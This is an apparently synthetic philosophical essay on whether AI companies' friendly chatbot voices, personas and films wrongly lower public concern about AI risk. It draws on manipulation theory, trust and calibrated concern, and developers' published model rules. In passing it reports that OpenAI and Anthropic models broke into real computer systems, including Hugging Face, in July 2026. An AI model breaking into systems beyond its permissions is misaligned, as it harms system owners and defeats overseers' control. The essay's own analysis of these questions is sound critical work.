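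A chatbot's voice gives people no evidence about how dangerous AI is, and neither does a nostalgic film about a road trip. If either makes people less worried about AI, it has changed their attitude without giving them a reason. Doing that on purpose is manipulation, which is wrong unless something justifies it. Companies therefore shouldn't use a product's voice or a film's mood to lower concern about AI.

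The argument's weak point is the claim that influencing people without giving reasons is always manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised March 2026) surveys their definitions, most of which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason comes closest to the objection, but it is hard to make that idea cover the right cases. Taken literally, it describes subliminal advertising as people imagine it, which works without the target thinking at all. That doesn't fit a chatbot's voice, which users hear and can think about. Taken loosely, the idea covers every influence that isn't rational, including a name, a joke and a soothing tone. But as Noggle points out, it would then also cover dressing up for a job interview,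 since one good suit is poor evidence of what somebody is like from day to day. Few people would call the suit manipulative, and a friendly persona is similar, because people expect a company to present its product at its best.

According to the trickery account, manipulators cause people to have faulty beliefs, attention or emotions. Beliefs are faulty if they are false, attention if it goes to things that matter little to the choice, and emotions if they don't suit the situation. For example, advertisers used the Marlboro man to link vitality to a product that causes lung cancer. On this account, OpenAI's films about cooking and road trips would be manipulative if they distracted people who were deciding what to think about AI's dangers, but not if a viewer was only wondering whether ChatGPT could help with dinner.

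Whether a calming voice is trickery depends on whether calm is the right response to AI, and supporters of the account disagree about whose judgment settles that. Some go by what the influencer believes, so a developer who thinks AI is safe doesn't manipulate people by calming them, but a developer who is privately alarmed does, even if their chatbots sound identical. Others go by whether calm really is inappropriate, which nobody can yet determine for AI as a whole because the risk is contested.

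Pressure means tactics such as nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail, and almost no friendly feature uses them. A pleasant chatbot would not be pressuring its user unless it did something like act hurt whenever the user mentioned the dangers of AI.

### Hidden aims and careless ones

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most useful account here, defining manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people's decisions in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. An influence can be open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it, as long as their ordinary assumptions about it are right. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette pack assume, correctly, that health officials want to put them off smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures so that smokers would drink instead,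 the influence would be hidden and smokers could rightly feel manipulated.

People similarly assume that a company gives its chatbot a warm voice to make the product pleasant and to bring them back. If they are right, the company is hiding nothing. But if the company chose the voice so that users would worry less about AI and support weaker regulation, their assumption would be wrong and the voice would be manipulative, even though it sounded the same. On this account, a name, a joke or a nostalgic film can be innocent or manipulative depending on the company's aim. An advertisement that openly argued that AI is safe would not be manipulative, however sentimental it was.

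Susser and colleagues add that manipulation is more worrying when it exploits people's weaknesses and targets individuals. Their clearest case comes from a leaked Facebook document that, according to a 2017 newspaper report, described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt insecure. Facebook denied offering this. A comparable chatbot would recognize an anxious user and become more soothing whenever the conversation turned to AI's dangers. A chatbot that used the same friendly tone with everyone would be much less troubling.

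This account requires the hidden influence to be intentional, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot's warmth if the developer never chose it. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *All Too Human* that developers deliberately give a system some human-like features, such as a name, a human voice or an icon that suggests it is typing. Other human-like features emerge by accident because language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about their own feelings and experiences.

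The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation covers some of these cases. Noggle summarizes it as the view that manipulators are negligent, because they try to influence people without caring whether their method shows people any reasons. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) similarly argues for looking beyond intentions. People who let a generative model find the "winning" design may end up using dark patterns (designs that trick or pressure users) because they didn't care how the design worked.

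A company might test twenty voices and keep the one that leaves users least worried about AI. If nobody there asks whether those users have less reason to worry, the company is manipulating them by Klenk's standard, even without intending to mislead them. This is a more plausible route to manipulation than a secret plan, because the company only has to measure users' worry without asking what the results mean.

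*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) treats human-like design as deception, deliberate or not, once the design extends to claims of humanlikeness, agency and selfhood. A friendly tone probably wouldn't count as deception by this standard, but a claim of friendship might. Evan Selinger gives an example in *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (Blog of the APA, 2025). ChatGPT had once told him that it couldn't form friendships. Two years later he asked one of its voices, Juniper, whether they were friends, and it replied, "Of course we are!" That answer is clearly deceptive, because it misleads people about what the machine is, but it isn't clearly reassurance about AI, since it doesn't directly tell them anything about how dangerous AI is.

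### Feelings, facts and ordinary advertising

Defenders of friendly design can reply that appeals to feeling aren't always manipulative, because an emotion can be a fitting response to facts. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body don't seem manipulative, even when they show smokers nothing new, because fear suits the danger. Calm would likewise suit a safe technology. The defenders are right that not every appeal to feeling is manipulative, but the pictures show the harm that the viewer should fear, whereas a chatbot could sound just as warm if AI were very dangerous. Smoking is also well known to kill, while experts still dispute how dangerous AI is.

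Another reply is that all advertising works partly by feeling. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared its targets to a man attacked by demons that made him crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. The philosopher Robert Arrington answered that advertising very rarely manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips collected a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power. If they are right, a film about a young man learning to do a pull-up doesn't threaten anyone's judgment, but it probably does little to reassure people about AI either.

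However, Susser and colleagues suggest that we might tolerate some outside influence on what we buy but want less interference with our political decisions, where they consider autonomy more fundamental. The comparison with ordinary advertising is therefore a good defense of films that sell ChatGPT, but a weaker defense of films meant to change what people think governments should do about AI.

Chatbots also differ from films. Selinger considers the objection that people will learn to live with human-like AI as they have with fiction. He answers that a film has clear boundaries and a fixed ending, while a chatbot adapts to its user and can go on forever. Its users also know little about the corporate motives behind its behavior. They may therefore find it harder to keep the distance that lets people enjoy a horror film without fearing an attack.

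Even if some friendly design is manipulative, it isn't necessarily wrong. Most philosophers think manipulation is sometimes justified, for instance when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to calm each other's insecurities and make social life easier. A chatbot that puts a nervous beginner at ease is doing much the same thing, and it helps the user overcome a private difficulty. But concern about AI is partly a judgment about what companies and governments should do, so reducing it isn't simply a kindness to the person who feels it.

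### Humanwashing

Friendly design is hardest to defend when it gives people false ideas about what a machine can do. Gabriela Scorici and colleagues call this humanwashing, which they define as a deceptive use of AI-enabled machines that misleads the public, intentionally or unintentionally, about the machines' capabilities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to today's AI products. The word is modeled on greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look kinder to the environment than they are. In both cases the company knows the facts and its own intentions, while the public sees mainly what the company chooses to show.

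The original examples were robots, which could deceive people by making AI seem either more advanced or more harmless than it was. Sophia, a talking robot with a human-like face, became a celebrity, and critics complained that it misled the public and policymakers about how advanced AI was. Boston Dynamics developed robots with American military funding and later released a popular video of its robots dancing. Its four-legged robot Spot isn't a weapon, but another company has shown an almost identical machine carrying a gun. The fear is that charming videos stop people from thinking about such uses.

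The charge against Boston Dynamics is only partly convincing. The gun was on a competitor's robot, and Boston Dynamics labels videos of machines it developed with government help. A dancing robot could still make people think all robots of this kind are harmless, but Scorici and colleagues offered no audience research to show that it does. They called for experiments on how viewers respond.

Chatbots call for similar care. OpenAI and Anthropic models both broke into real computer systems in incidents that came to light in July 2026, and the same companies' chatbots greet people with jokes. The jokes would be humanwashing if they led users to believe that the technology couldn't carry out such break-ins. Anthropic reported its own incidents, which makes it harder to accuse the company of concealing them, but many chatbot users will never read an incident report.

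### The company as judge in its own case

An AI company that reassures the public about AI has a conflict of interest, because it earns more and faces fewer legal limits when people worry less. To reduce their worry responsibly, it must first judge how much worry is justified. But nobody should have the final say on a question when their own income depends on the answer, so AI companies shouldn't decide how worried the public ought to be. This objection applies even to a company that is sincere and doesn't manipulate anyone, since honest people also misjudge questions when they have money at stake.

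In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel describes such a conflict at Anthropic. Nossel is a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms, though the views in the commentary are her own and not necessarily the Board's. She was responding to the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have.

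Nossel sees a "likability trap" in Anthropic's approach. The company wants people to like Claude and emphasizes that Claude should be ethical, helpful and caring. It says less about how a likable chatbot makes money by keeping people engaged and attached. Nossel says users might dislike the company's motives if they saw them clearly. She bases her warning on social media. Facebook told investors in 2012 that it had been built to accomplish a social mission, and it adopted a human rights policy in 2021, but users and employees felt betrayed as its commercial motives became clearer.

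Nossel finds Anthropic's aspirations sincere and credits the company for publishing them, which most AI companies avoid doing. But she objects that Anthropic promises in the constitution that Claude will mean well, yet gives users no rights if it doesn't. She wants users to have explanations, ways to contest harmful answers, and independent oversight that separates judgment from commercial incentives.

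Nossel's commentary supports the objection only in part. Facebook's history is a reason to be wary of Anthropic, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic will do. She is also writing mainly about attachment to one product, and someone can like Claude while dreading AI. Her remedies wouldn't easily deal with reassurance, because users can appeal against a harmful answer or an unexplained refusal, but people who have become too calm about AI don't know they have anything to appeal against.

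*Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (Branch, 2026) is harsher and accuses the whole industry. J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy at Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, argues that technology companies treat an accountability problem as a public relations problem. His examples are Meta's academy for training people to build data centers, Anthropic's plan to place young people in nonprofits to spread the use of AI, and a partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft to train teachers. He suspects that Anthropic named its program Claude Corps to remind people of the Peace Corps.

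Branch admits that the programs may help some people, and he has no evidence from inside the companies that their purpose is to calm the public. He is also an advocate with a cause of his own. But he is right that a company can respond to distrust either by changing what people object to or by changing how they feel about it. If artists resent a company for training its models on their work without permission, a fellowship for nonprofits does not address their complaint. The company chooses which response to make, and it would have to pay for changing what people object to.

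AI companies know their systems best, so a rule that excluded their judgment would throw away the best information available. They also have a reason to be careful, since a disaster would badly hurt them. These points support having companies disclose what they know, but not letting them decide alone how people should feel about AI. Companies also know most about their own current models and much less about jobs, elections or what later systems will do, which are a large part of what worries people.

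Selinger proposes that developers give a product only the human-like features it needs to work. A developer who wanted to add more would have to credibly explain why they were beneficial and didn't impose undue risks. This would at least make companies state their purposes, including when they wanted a voice to lower concern about AI. But the conflict of interest would remain unless someone outside the company could reject the explanation.

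### The public's say over its own risks

The democratic objection would apply even if nobody made money from AI. People who never use a chatbot may still lose work to AI or be harmed in an accident involving it, so they are entitled to a say in how governments regulate it. How concerned they are affects how they vote and what they ask of officials. If a company or government lowers that concern through design instead of argument, it interferes with the public's say over risks that the public bears.

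This objection also helps explain what might be wrong with manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Critics of reassurance who agree with her need to identify that right, and the right to take part in decisions about AI is a strong candidate.

Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, criticized institutions that treat public distrust as a defect in the public. *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (Wynne, 2006) traces this habit to the conflict over nuclear power in the 1970s. Experts complained that people feared nuclear plants because they didn't understand that routine emissions were less dangerous than driving or cycling. The comparison counted only deaths from routine emissions. People who accepted every figure could still oppose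 nuclear power, because they were also worried about radioactive waste, uranium mining, nuclear weapons and civil liberties, and wanted to know how many more plants would follow.

Critics call this way of explaining opposition the deficit model. A committee of Britain's House of Lords rejected it in 2000, but Wynne finds that institutions kept reinventing it. The original explanation was that people lacked scientific knowledge. Later versions held that people lacked trust, didn't understand that science can't offer certainty, wrongly held scientists responsible for how others used their work, or didn't know enough about the benefits. Wynne accepts that the public is often ignorant, but denies that this explains why people opposed genetically modified crops. In one set of surveys, over 30% of people seemed to think that only genetically modified tomatoes contained genes. *Moving from trust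 to trustworthiness*, an article on a Scottish health data program, reports that researchers have widely criticized attempts to "correct" public mistrust by spreading facts.

Hilliard and colleagues rely on the deficit model when they blame fear of AI above all on a lack of education. Amodei blames institutions, including his own company, for failing to deliver what they promised, which is closer to Wynne's explanation. Reassurance by design can go further than the deficit model, because a product with a soothing voice can lower concern without correcting any mistakes, whereas scientists who think the public is ignorant at least try to teach it something.

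Citing studies that used open questions instead of fixed survey answers, Wynne reports that people were typically concerned about effects nobody had predicted. They didn't usually demand an end to the technology, but wanted institutions to admit that surprises were possible, have an accountable plan for dealing with them, and let the public debate the interests and purposes behind the innovation. Repeating that the known risks were small did not address these concerns and could make distrust worse. American opinion about AI looks similar in one respect, since most people in the September poll wanted to slow its development, not stop it.

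By this standard, Anthropic's promise to report on its response to the public's questions, including its failures, is better than a soothing film alone. But the company still decides what to build and why. Even a consultation can serve mainly to remove opposition, and Wynne finds signs of this in a 2004 British government plan. The plan called for early public debate partly because skepticism might hold technologies back once they were ready for use.

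Wynne doesn't show that the public is always right. One of his examples is the dispute over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which some parents refused because they believed a false claim that it caused autism. Correcting a mistake like that is not undemocratic. His argument is stronger when people and experts disagree about which dangers should count, or who should bear them, than when they disagree about a fact that researchers have settled.

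Another reply is that films, journalists and campaigners already affect how worried people are, so a company that stayed silent would leave the subject to others. This is a good reason to let companies argue in public, as Zuckerberg did in his essay, but not to let them use a chatbot's manner in place of an argument. The harm also depends on the size of the effect, since a voice that hardly changes anyone's concern can't do much damage to democracy.

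### If the reassuring message is true

If AI is as safe as its warm voice makes it seem, the charge of humanwashing fails, because nobody has a false idea of what the machines can do. The charge of trickery also fails if it depends on whether people's emotions are actually inappropriate.

The charge of hidden influence applies even if the public's calm is justified. Susser and colleagues imagine friends who want you to drink less and secretly arrange for you to see accurate articles about the calories in alcohol. You make a better choice, but your friends have still manipulated you. A company that secretly used a persona to produce justified calm would be manipulating the public in the same way. It would also be negligent in Klenk's sense if it had never checked whether the calm was justified.

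The conflict of interest also remains, but a company can do something about it. A judge who rules on a relative's case may reach the right verdict, but other people have no good reason to rely on it until someone independent has reviewed it. If outside experts with full access to the evidence confirmed that AI was safe, the company's financial interest would matter much less.

The democratic objection is the strongest, because the size of a risk doesn't determine whether people must accept it. A town may believe a report that a data center is safe and still not want one. Voters could also accept that AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still want stricter laws because of what it does to jobs, or because they don't want a few companies to have so much power. A true statement about safety can help them decide, if they get it as a claim they can examine and weigh against everything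 else they care about.

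## The view that reassurance must match the evidence

People who accept most of the objections to reassurance may still want the public to be less afraid when there is less to fear. They can take the middle position that companies should aim for calibrated concern, which rises and falls with the evidence of danger. On this view, a company does nothing wrong if it tells people true things about AI's risks and they calm down as a result. But it may not make calm the goal and look for a voice or a film that produces it.

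### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) defended a similar view in *How to trust intelligently*. She called the common goal of building more trust "a stupid aim," because sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't. She argued that trust is well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she mentioned the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. They already trusted too much, and a campaign to raise confidence in fund managers might only have led more people to invest with him.

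By the same reasoning, a fall in the share of Americans who worry about AI would be good news if AI systems had stopped breaking into other people's computers, but bad news if the break-ins had continued and better advertising had reassured people.

The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* explains that nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other person decides whether to give it. An audit can properly affect trust only by revealing whether someone is trustworthy, so a good audit will sometimes reduce trust. Similarly, an outside evaluation of an AI model is a legitimate source of reassurance because it could have come out badly.

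This standard doesn't require proof of safety. A lecture published by the University of Cambridge argues that people need trust because guarantees are never complete, and that they don't need to trust anyone when they have proof.

O'Neill's argument needs some adjustment to fit AI products. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains the view that trusting people differs from merely relying on them. If you count on a colleague to bring you lunch but they never committed to doing so, you are relying on them rather than trusting them. People rely on a chatbot partly as they rely on a chair, but the company behind it makes promises it can keep or break. O'Neill's question about honesty therefore applies more naturally to the company than to the chatbot.

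### The Emotional Alignment Design Policy

In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) proposed a related rule for products. They argued that designers should make artificial entities produce emotional reactions in users that suit the entities' real capacities and moral status. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as a cat does and a car doesn't.

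A design overshoots if it makes people react as though a system had more moral status than it has, and undershoots if it makes them react as though it had less. An overshooting design might give a chatbot that feels nothing such a charming interface that a parent buys it luxury features instead of paying for a child's emergency dental care. As an example of undershooting, Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine an AI with the inner life of an adult human inside a bland box. It longs to live, but can only display a message that deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks.

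A design can also produce the wrong kind of emotion. In another of their examples, a company builds digital assistants that want rest and recreation, then makes them express satisfaction with working 168 hours a week. Users would feel pleased for assistants that were miserable. People already make this mistake with flat-faced dogs, whose labored breathing they find cute.

Telling people the truth about a machine isn't always enough if its design suggests otherwise. If a machine with an expressive face and voice carries a label saying it isn't sentient (that it has no feelings such as pleasure or pain), its user might believe the label and still feel that somebody is there, or might start to doubt the label because of that feeling. Schwitzgebel and Sebo consider such a design flawed in at least one respect but possibly acceptable overall. They also make an exception for fiction and role-play,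 where someone can mourn an AI companion as they would a film character, as long as their ordinary attitudes return when the story ends.

Experts disagree about which AI systems, if any, could have moral status, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo want designs to reflect that disagreement. A developer could train a chatbot to express uncertainty when asked about its own status and to explain why. Systems that are more likely to have moral status could have more features like faces and voices, but users shouldn't be left confident that a system has an intermediate moral status. If a system probably acts on goals of its own but probably feels nothing, its design should suggest agency without suggesting feeling. People who think that only feeling matters, and people who think agency is enough, could then each act on their own values.

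Users may be more likely to err in one direction than the other. If they tend to see too much humanity in a chatbot, its developer can tone down the human-like features to correct for this and still be aiming at an accurate reaction. It is harder to justify aiming at an inaccurate reaction on the grounds that it would do less harm. For example, a developer might make a system seem less human than it is so that it can't talk attached users into hurting themselves. Schwitzgebel and Sebo say this is arguably a kind of deception and leave open whether it is justified in ordinary circumstances.

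### From moral status to danger

Using Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy to judge reassurance extends their argument, because they didn't apply it to the dangers of AI. Under the extended policy, a product should leave people as concerned about AI as the evidence supports, and concerned about the right things. A product would overshoot if it frightened people without good reason. It would undershoot if it over-reassured them, by telling or showing them that a risk is smaller or more certain than the evidence supports. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman has long warned officials against over-reassurance. A product would produce the wrong kind of emotion if it made people afraid of walking robots when they had more reason to fear software that breaks into computers.

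Much of the original argument still works after this change. Fear leads to action just as empathy does, so a mismatch between either feeling and the facts can do harm. The point about labels also applies. Anthropic states in its constitution for Claude that AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in human history, but someone who has read that may still feel at ease after months of pleasant conversations with Claude. Schwitzgebel and Sebo warn that some companies will have an incentive to "turn down" emotional engagement to avoid regulation. They meant users' empathy for AI systems, but companies have the same incentive to turn down users' fear.

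The extension is weaker in other ways. Moral status belongs to the system in front of the user, whereas much of the danger of AI comes from other companies' systems or from models that nobody has built yet. A recipe chatbot may be as harmless as its calm voice suggests, so a user who concludes from that voice that AI as a whole is harmless is partly responsible for the mistake.

Danger also depends on how people respond to it, while moral status generally doesn't. Pitying a cat doesn't make it matter less, but public fear can make a technology safer, as it may have done with flying. Calibrated concern therefore has to match the danger that would exist if people relaxed. Otherwise, whenever a precaution worked, the reduced danger would count as a reason to drop it.

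Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that governments might let adults buy emotionally misaligned products if they are clearly labeled, much as adults may smoke cigars. They add that harm to third parties could justify stricter rules. When people become complacent about AI, much of the harm would fall on third parties, so a label that protects the buyer does less to justify a reassuring chatbot than an AI companion.

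The extended policy is most convincing as a rule that designers should not use a product to make people more or less concerned than the evidence warrants. It is much less convincing as a duty to make every chatbot instill the right amount of worry, since someone filling in a tax form doesn't need the chatbot to sound worried about humanity's future. The rule also applies to campaigners who exaggerate how common a harm is because they think complacency is worse than excessive worry. They are trying to produce an inaccurate reaction for its effects, which is the kind of adjustment that Schwitzgebel and Sebo found hard to justify.

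### When lowering concern pays

Someone who cares only about consequences may ask when lowering public concern would do more good than harm. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is serious, *F* the cost of needless fear and *C* the cost of complacency. If a designer lowers concern and the danger is serious, society pays *C*, so the expected cost of lowering concern is *p* × *C*. If the designer leaves concern alone and the danger is not serious, society pays *F*, so the expected cost of leaving it alone is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Lowering concern pays when *pC* < (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

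*p* < *F* / (*F* + *C*)

Suppose complacency does 50 times as much harm as needless fear, so that *F* = 1 and *C* = 50. The break-even probability is then 1/51, or about 2%. The forecasting tournament that Hilliard and colleagues cite produced estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI both above and below this figure. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, reassurance is the better choice, because lowering concern has an expected harm of 0.19, compared with about 1 for leaving it alone. Reassurance is the worse choice at the AI experts' 3%, where the expected harms are 1.5 and 0.97.

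Nobody has measured *F* or *C*, and 50 is only an illustration. Other ratios move the line:

| Cost of complacency compared with needless fear | Break-even line | Does lowering concern pay at 0.38%? | Does it pay at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 50 times | 2.0% | Yes | No |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | No | No |

The two estimates lead to different conclusions about reassurance whenever complacency is between about 32 and 262 times as harmful as needless fear. Within that range, a decision to reassure the public relies on the superforecasters' estimate. People who equate *C* with the harm of extinction will probably put it far above the range, where reassurance is unjustified even on the superforecasters' estimate. But *C* should include only the harm that public concern would have prevented. If worried voters could do little to stop a catastrophe, complacency would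 do much less harm than the catastrophe itself.

The estimates also cover only extinction. If "serious danger" included mass unemployment or large-scale break-ins, *p* would be higher and *C* lower. Designers also gain little by arguing that a friendly voice has only a small effect. If the voice removes a little needless fear in one case and causes a little complacency in the other, both harms shrink together and the threshold stays the same.

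Companies have reason to draw a different line from the public's. Suppose a company bears all the harm from needless fear, because frightened people don't buy its products, but only a tenth of the harm from complacency, because most of that falls on others. For the company, *C* is 5 instead of 50, and its line is 1/6, or about 17%. An executive who honestly put the chance of serious danger at 10% could then conclude that reassurance was worthwhile, although the public's line was 2%. The conflict of interest can therefore affect the decision even if nobody lies about the risk.

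The calculation includes only the results of lowering concern, not the method used. So even when the chance of danger is far below the threshold, the calculation gives no reason to prefer a soothing voice to an explanation.

### Why mild unease hides the disagreement

When experts disagree, a chatbot whose tone reflects their average view can mislead users. Suppose half of all experts put the chance of serious danger from AI at 2% and the other half put it at 20%. The average is 11%, so a designer might give the chatbot a tone of mild unease whenever AI's risks come up. Users would naturally conclude that the experts are mildly uneasy, when in fact half are fairly relaxed and half are alarmed.

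The difference affects what people should do. If complacency does nine times as much harm as needless fear, the break-even probability is 10%, so the relaxed experts would recommend lowering concern and the alarmed ones would oppose it. The split also suggests that at least one group is missing something or making a bad assumption, and finding out which would be very useful. Knowing about the split therefore gives people a good reason to support more research, and to keep open the option of pausing development until the results are in. They wouldn't see that reason if they had only picked up a feeling of mild unease.

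Schwitzgebel and Sebo's warning against conveying a confident middling status applies here almost unchanged. A better design would show people what the experts disagree about. If someone asked about the break-ins of July 2026, for instance, a chatbot could explain in a couple of sentences why experts might interpret them so differently, which it could not do through tone of voice alone.

### Would the design have been different?

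A useful test of a reassuring design is whether it would have been different if the evidence had been worse. Airline accident statistics pass this test because more crashes would have produced worse figures. The hostesses Boeing Air Transport hired in 1930 do not. The airline would presumably have hired them even if flying had been twice as dangerous, since more passengers would have needed calming.

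The reasoning behind the test comes from probability. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and then hears a chatbot's warm voice. If its developer would have used that voice whether or not AI was dangerous, hearing it should leave her estimate at 10%. If the developer would have dropped the voice in half of the cases where AI was dangerous, and would always have used it otherwise, her estimate should fall to about 5%. Any further fall would be over-reassurance. (Signaling theory deals with the related question of which signs a company could not easily fake.)

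OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* suggest that ChatGPT's tone would fail the test, because it follows users' tastes and so doesn't indicate how dangerous AI is. In January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality of one model more conversational, in February it made that model's tone more measured, and in March it updated a newer model to cut unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. OpenAI's reasons for these changes concern how conversations feel, and users can also adjust the chatbot's warmth themselves.

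The notes don't present the tone as evidence of safety, so this isn't a criticism of OpenAI. A restaurant's wallpaper would fail the test too, which is a problem only if the owner hopes it will stop people from asking about the kitchen. Failing the test matters when a company uses a design to lower concern, or learns that the design has that effect and decides to rely on it.

A design also has to respond to the evidence in the right direction. A company that made its chatbot more soothing after every accident would fail this test. True statements can also give reassurance that doesn't match the evidence. If a company publishes nine encouraging safety tests and withholds a tenth, it hasn't lied, but the public would have read the same nine results whatever the tenth had found. So true information is a legitimate source of reassurance only if the company would also have released it had it been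 alarming.

Outsiders can't observe what a company would have done in other circumstances, but they can look at what it did when the evidence got worse. OpenAI paused parts of its training after its models broke into Hugging Face. It presumably would not have done so otherwise, so people could learn something from the pause that they could not learn from a friendly greeting. Outsiders can likewise judge Anthropic's promise to report its own shortcomings by whether the reports describe any serious failures.

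### The developers' own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for their models that come close to the middle position. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should be calibrated, expressing beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude may appeal to people's emotions only in ways that are "accurate and relevant." It must not create false impressions, even through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It also must not give deliberately vague answers to placate people.

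These rules allow kindness. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done. It can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. Likewise, Claude could comfort a user who is frightened about AI by explaining what people are doing about the risks, but not by playing the risks down.

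The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* took a similar line. Under its rules, the company's models must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, whether through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. It also forbids white lies. In one example, a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model may not tell him that she certainly will, because it would be lying "to reduce the user's anxiety." OpenAI also committed not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes. A chatbot that soothed away voters' worries about AI would be hard to reconcile with that commitment. According to OpenAI's release notes, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits."

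The two documents largely agree with O'Neill on trust. OpenAI writes that "trust is earned" through actions as well as communication. Askell and colleagues want Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. They add that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could have an outsized effect on society. The same reasoning applies to nudging people to feel calm about AI.

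The rules differ more on who can override them, and here Anthropic's published rules are stricter. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, explicit instructions from OpenAI, a business customer or the user could override the default ban on lying. In one example, a business tells the model to call itself Fred and hide that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves of the answer "I'm not sure." OpenAI warned, however, that businesses that use its models to mislead people may break its usage policies. Anthropic also lets businesses give Claude another name and personality, and Claude may decline to confirm what it is. But it must never directly deny being Claude, and businesses may not have it use deceptive tactics that could harm users.

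Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow the rules. A larger gap is that the rules cover how a model behaves, not the films and slogans that marketing departments choose. Hardly any advertisement could satisfy a ban on selective emphasis, so it would be unreasonable to apply one to a film about cooking dinner with ChatGPT. But the standard is fair for a film meant to change how people see the dangers of AI, such as Anthropic's "There's hope in hard questions." A company that thinks its chatbot should meet this standard has little basis for calling it impractical.

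### Can an interface convey a probability?

A skeptic may object that the middle position is impossible to follow, because no interface can convey a probability. A voice can sound cheerful or grave, but nobody could tell a 1% danger from a 3% danger by its tone. Yet if complacency does 50 times as much harm as needless fear, reassurance is justified at 1% and not at 3%. If designers can't produce calibrated concern, the skeptic concludes, they may as well just make their products pleasant.

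Weather apps display the chance of rain, so the objection is false if taken literally. Forecasters can give a number because they have long records to check their methods against. A designer who wanted to display the chance of an AI catastrophe would have no agreed figure to use. Chatbots can also express uncertainty in words. The October 2025 Model Spec told OpenAI's models to do this in ordinary language and to avoid percentages unless asked, but to be more explicit when the stakes were high.

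The objection is right that tone can't convey the size of a risk, but that doesn't help the defenders of reassurance. A warm voice can't convey whether the danger is 3% or 0.38%, so it isn't a truthful way to inform people that AI is safe, even if AI is safe.

Supporters of the middle position can reply with a weaker requirement. They can ask a developer only to make its claims about danger in words that people can check, and not to imply them through the product's voice. The voice would then not have to express exactly the right amount of concern. Some tone is unavoidable, though, and a warm one might lower concern even if nobody wanted it to. A developer could correct for this, as Schwitzgebel and Sebo's sniper corrects for wind, but first someone would have to measure whether friendly design raises or lowers people's concern, and by how much.

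## Does friendly design lower people's concern?

Critics of reassurance by design fear that a warm chatbot makes people complacent about AI, while defenders hope that it relieves exaggerated fears. Both assume that a warm chatbot makes people less worried about AI, which researchers could test. So far they have mostly studied narrower questions, such as whether people trust a particular chatbot or how risky they think it is to follow its advice. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they gave people a friendlier or less friendly version of the same chatbot and then measured how worried they were about AI in general.

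### How warmth might lead to calm

According to the usual theory, a name, a face or a chatty tone makes a machine seem more like a person, which leads people to trust it more. They may think it is competent and reliable (cognitive trust) or feel that it cares about them (affective trust). People who trust an adviser see less risk in following its advice. But public concern about AI would fall only if people also concluded from using one chatbot that AI in general was safer.

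Friendly design could also lower concern more directly, through the affect heuristic, which is people's tendency to judge what they like as less risky because they consult their feelings instead of working out the odds. Someone who loves motorcycles may think they are safer than someone who hates the noise does, although the accident figures are the same for both. Likewise, people who enjoy talking to ChatGPT might come to like AI, and therefore think it less dangerous, without learning anything about how dangerous it is.

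### Whether human-like features raise trust

The largest experiment found that human-like design had almost no effect on trust. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries chat briefly with an OpenAI model about everyday subjects. The most human-like version had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, uneven response times, informal language and a warm, empathetic manner. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and stuck to facts. Participants then decided how many points to entrust to the AI in a game with real rewards.

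People entrusted practically the same amount to both versions of the chatbot. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, and further tests ruled out an average effect that large. People wrote more to the human-like chatbot (an effect of 0.25), so a company could gain their attention without gaining their trust. They also found it more human but no more competent or intelligent, which may explain why they didn't trust it more.

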